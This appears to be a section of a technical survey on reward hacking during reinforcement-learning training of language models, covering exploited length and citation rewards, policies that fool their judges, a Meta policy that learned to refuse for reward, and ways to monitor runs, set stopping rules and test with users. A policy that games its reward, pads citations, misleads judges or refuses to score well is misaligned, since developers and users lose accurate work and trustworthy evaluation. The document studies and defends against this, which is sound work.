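A penalty added to discourage an exploit is another reward that the policy can exploit, and it can do more damage than the original problem.

*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes three attempts to shorten a policy's reasoning. Rewarding the shortest reasoning in each group reduced the reasoning length to zero. Penalising reasoning that was either too long or too short cut the length by 60% but lowered the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, by more than 25 points. The third attempt penalised only excessive length, which preserved quality as measured by the judge and set no target length.

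*Copying Is Not Grounding* describes a penalty on sentences copied from the source documents, which the developers used because they wanted answers in the policy's own words. They chose the smallest penalty at which copying a sentence earned no more reward than writing a new one. Even so, the policy's refusals suggested that the penalty was pushing it away from the documents, and the developers expected a larger penalty to make this worse.

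In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026), an extra reward for citing real statutes rose from 0.542 to 0.934 during training, while the score on the legal task rose only from 0.667 to 0.669. The reward was the fraction of citations that were real, so the policy could raise it by adding real citations without removing invented ones. For example, an answer with two real citations and two invented ones scores 0.5. Adding twelve more real citations raises this to 14/16, or 0.875, even if none of the twelve is relevant and both invented citations remain.

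The remedy in that project was to drop the extra citation reward once it stopped contributing to the legal task. The resulting policy earned less citation reward but did better on the task. The same remedy suits any added bonus or penalty whose own measure keeps improving while performance on the main task stalls.

### Monitoring quality during the run

The usual recommendation is to score samples with a second judge, from a different model family, that has no part in the reward. If that judge's scores fall while the reward rises, the developer has good reason to stop. If both rise, that is much weaker evidence that the run is going well, because the policy may have learned to mislead both judges. In two of the Gemma runs in which the policy exploited its judge, a Qwen judge that had supplied no reward accepted about 35% of the policy's wrong answers before training and 62–64% afterwards.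 GPT-4.1 likewise gave high scores to the Meta policy.

The second judge is more useful if its task also differs from the first judge's. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) trained a policy to rewrite search queries. To evaluate it, a separate, frozen model wrote an answer from the documents each query retrieved. Two outside judges then scored the answer against a reference without seeing the training rubric. These judges never read text written by the policy, so it couldn't flatter them or address them directly.

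**Known answers.** Where correct answers exist, the developer can measure exploitation itself. Wang first set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of the policy's correct answers before training. He then tracked what share of the wrong answers passed the same threshold. If this share was $f_0$ at the start and is $f$ now, the judge has lost

$$h = \frac{f - f_0}{1 - f_0}$$

of its original ability to reject wrong answers. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 26.5% of the smaller policy's wrong answers at first and 86% later, so $h$ was (0.86 − 0.265)/0.735, or 0.81. It passed 0.3 after about 17 steps and 0.5 after about 26. An evaluation every 100 steps would have missed the whole change.

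The labels need checking too. Wang examined 300 answers that the judge had accepted but the marking program had rejected, and found that the program had misread 17 of them.

When training on open-ended requests, a developer can mix in some factual questions with known answers. A drop in accuracy on these questions is a clear warning, but good results are less reassuring because the policy may have learned to exploit the reward model only on essays or stories.

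A program can track answer length, repeated lines, refusals and answers cut off at the length limit. These counts require almost no computation and would have revealed some of the worst failures. A refusal count would have exposed the Meta policy's strategy, and a count of repeated opening lines would have exposed the template that one story policy kept using. Tracking cut-off answers matters because a judge may accept them. One of Wang's judges accepted 97% of the wrong answers that stopped mid-solution at the 256-token limit.

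Refusals should be counted separately for each type of request. If medical questions make up 2% of the prompts and a policy starts refusing all of them, the overall refusal rate rises by at most two percentage points.

**People reading samples.** Liu and colleagues found the refusal strategy by reading outputs, after the gold evaluator had missed it. A random sample of 100 answers has a 99.4% chance of including a trick that appears in 5% of answers, but only a 63% chance if the trick appears in 1%. It therefore also helps to read the answers with the highest rewards, where a successful trick is more common, and to read several in a row, since a template is easy to miss in a single answer.

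### Applying a stopping rule to a real run

The over-optimised run from the story experiments shows how a stopping rule would work. Its policy and reasoning judge have 4 billion parameters each. The table also includes a policy trained with the untrained version of the judge. The gold ratings are all on the same scale, but the trained judge's ratings are on a different one.

| Step | Gold rating, trained judge | Trained judge's own rating | Gold rating, untrained judge |
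|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 320 | 803 | 1808 | – |
| 450 | 577 | – | 414 |
| 460 | 502 | 1972 | 542 |

Suppose the developer stops training after five consecutive evaluations (50 steps) without a new highest gold rating, and keeps the best snapshot. The run's highest rating was 803, at step 320, so training would stop by step 370. This would save at least 90 steps of computation and keep the run's highest-rated policy. The developer would have had no reason to stop based on the trained judge's own rating.

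The rule requires five evaluations because single ratings are noisy. Between steps 450 and 460, the policy trained with the untrained judge gained 128 points, far more than ten steps of training would likely produce. A developer who stopped at the first drop in rating would often stop too early.

More comparisons reduce the noise in the win rate. A policy 100 Elo points worse than the best snapshot should win about 36% of comparisons with it. With 200 prompts, the standard error is about 3.5 percentage points, so 36% would be clearly below an even split. With 40 prompts, the standard error is about 8 percentage points, so the result would be much less certain.

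The rule also requires a saved snapshot to go back to. Raychev and colleagues' training script saved the policy's weights only every 50 steps, so the nearest usable policies would have been those from steps 300 and 350. Because the highest of 47 noisy ratings is partly due to luck, the developer should test the chosen snapshot again on new prompts before relying on its score.

An actual project has no gold evaluator, so the rating has to come from the independent measures described above. The rule is reliable only if that rating is. The gold scores of the Meta policies that learned to refuse kept rising, so a rule based on those scores would not have caught the problem. A second rule should therefore pause the run until someone has read the outputs whenever a score suddenly starts climbing faster, or refusals, length or repetition move outside their usual range.

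A good stopping point for one policy may not suit another. With the same 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy at around step 130. The developers of the Indic model chose the checkpoint from step 20 to limit how far the policy had drifted, although another checkpoint scored higher with the judge. The step-20 checkpoint still had some regressions, which were also visible later in training.

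### Testing the finished policy on users

A trial with real users measures whether they do better with the system, which the training judge can't measure. The clearest example involving a generative judge is Alibaba's E-GenRM project.

E-GenRM reads a shopping conversation and two possible responses. It writes weighted criteria and scores each response on them, and a program adds up the scores. Its training pairs come from records of real shopping. The preferred response fits what the shopper did next, such as which product they bought, and the other usually contains one deliberate fault. During GRPO training, E-GenRM receives a reward for the right verdict and a smaller one for factual claims that the available evidence supports.

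The 27-billion-parameter judge was right in both orders on 82.6% of the 373 test decisions. The best rival, a Gemini model with a rubric, scored 80.4%, a difference of eight decisions. The claimed lead of 7 points is based on the judge's score of 87.4% when it could look up product information and reviews, which the rivals could not do.

Sun and colleagues then used E-GenRM to train Taobao's shopping assistant. With GRPO, the assistant's overall score from a separate evaluation model rose from 0.653 to 0.728, compared with 0.715 using rewards from a Gemini judge calibrated by experts. With DPO, the assistant scored 0.705 using E-GenRM and 0.686 using the Gemini judge, although the Gemini-trained version scored higher on the suitability of its recommended products.

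Finally, they ran a 14-day trial on Taobao. The share of conversations that effectively helped the shopper rose by 1.39 percentage points ($p$ = 0.043), and user satisfaction rose by 2.33 points ($p$ = 0.008). If these $p$-values come from ordinary two-sided tests, the 95% confidence intervals are about 0.0 to 2.7 points for effective help and 0.6 to 4.1 points for satisfaction. The gain in satisfaction is fairly convincing, but the gain in effective help could be close to zero.

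The cause of the gains is less clear. Sun and colleagues don't report how many people took part or describe the control group's assistant, so the trial can't show that E-GenRM trains a better assistant than another judge would. The new assistant also showed product cards more often, by 7.5 points, and its slowest responses took 18% less time. Shoppers may have liked the speed or the cards more than the advice.

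A trial like this can detect exploits that make the system less useful to ordinary users. If the assistant had learned to refuse requests, satisfaction would almost certainly have fallen. But a shopper who believes a false claim about a product may leave satisfied, and 14 days may be too short for the disappointment to show up as returns or lost business.

Rare failures also don't show up in averages. Suppose the assistant recommends something dangerous in one conversation out of 10,000. Even if every affected shopper were dissatisfied, satisfaction would fall by only 0.01 points, far less than this trial's margin of error of about 1.7 points. The developer has to look for such failures directly, by testing the assistant on risky requests and checking the facts in a sample of its conversations, including those that users rated highly.
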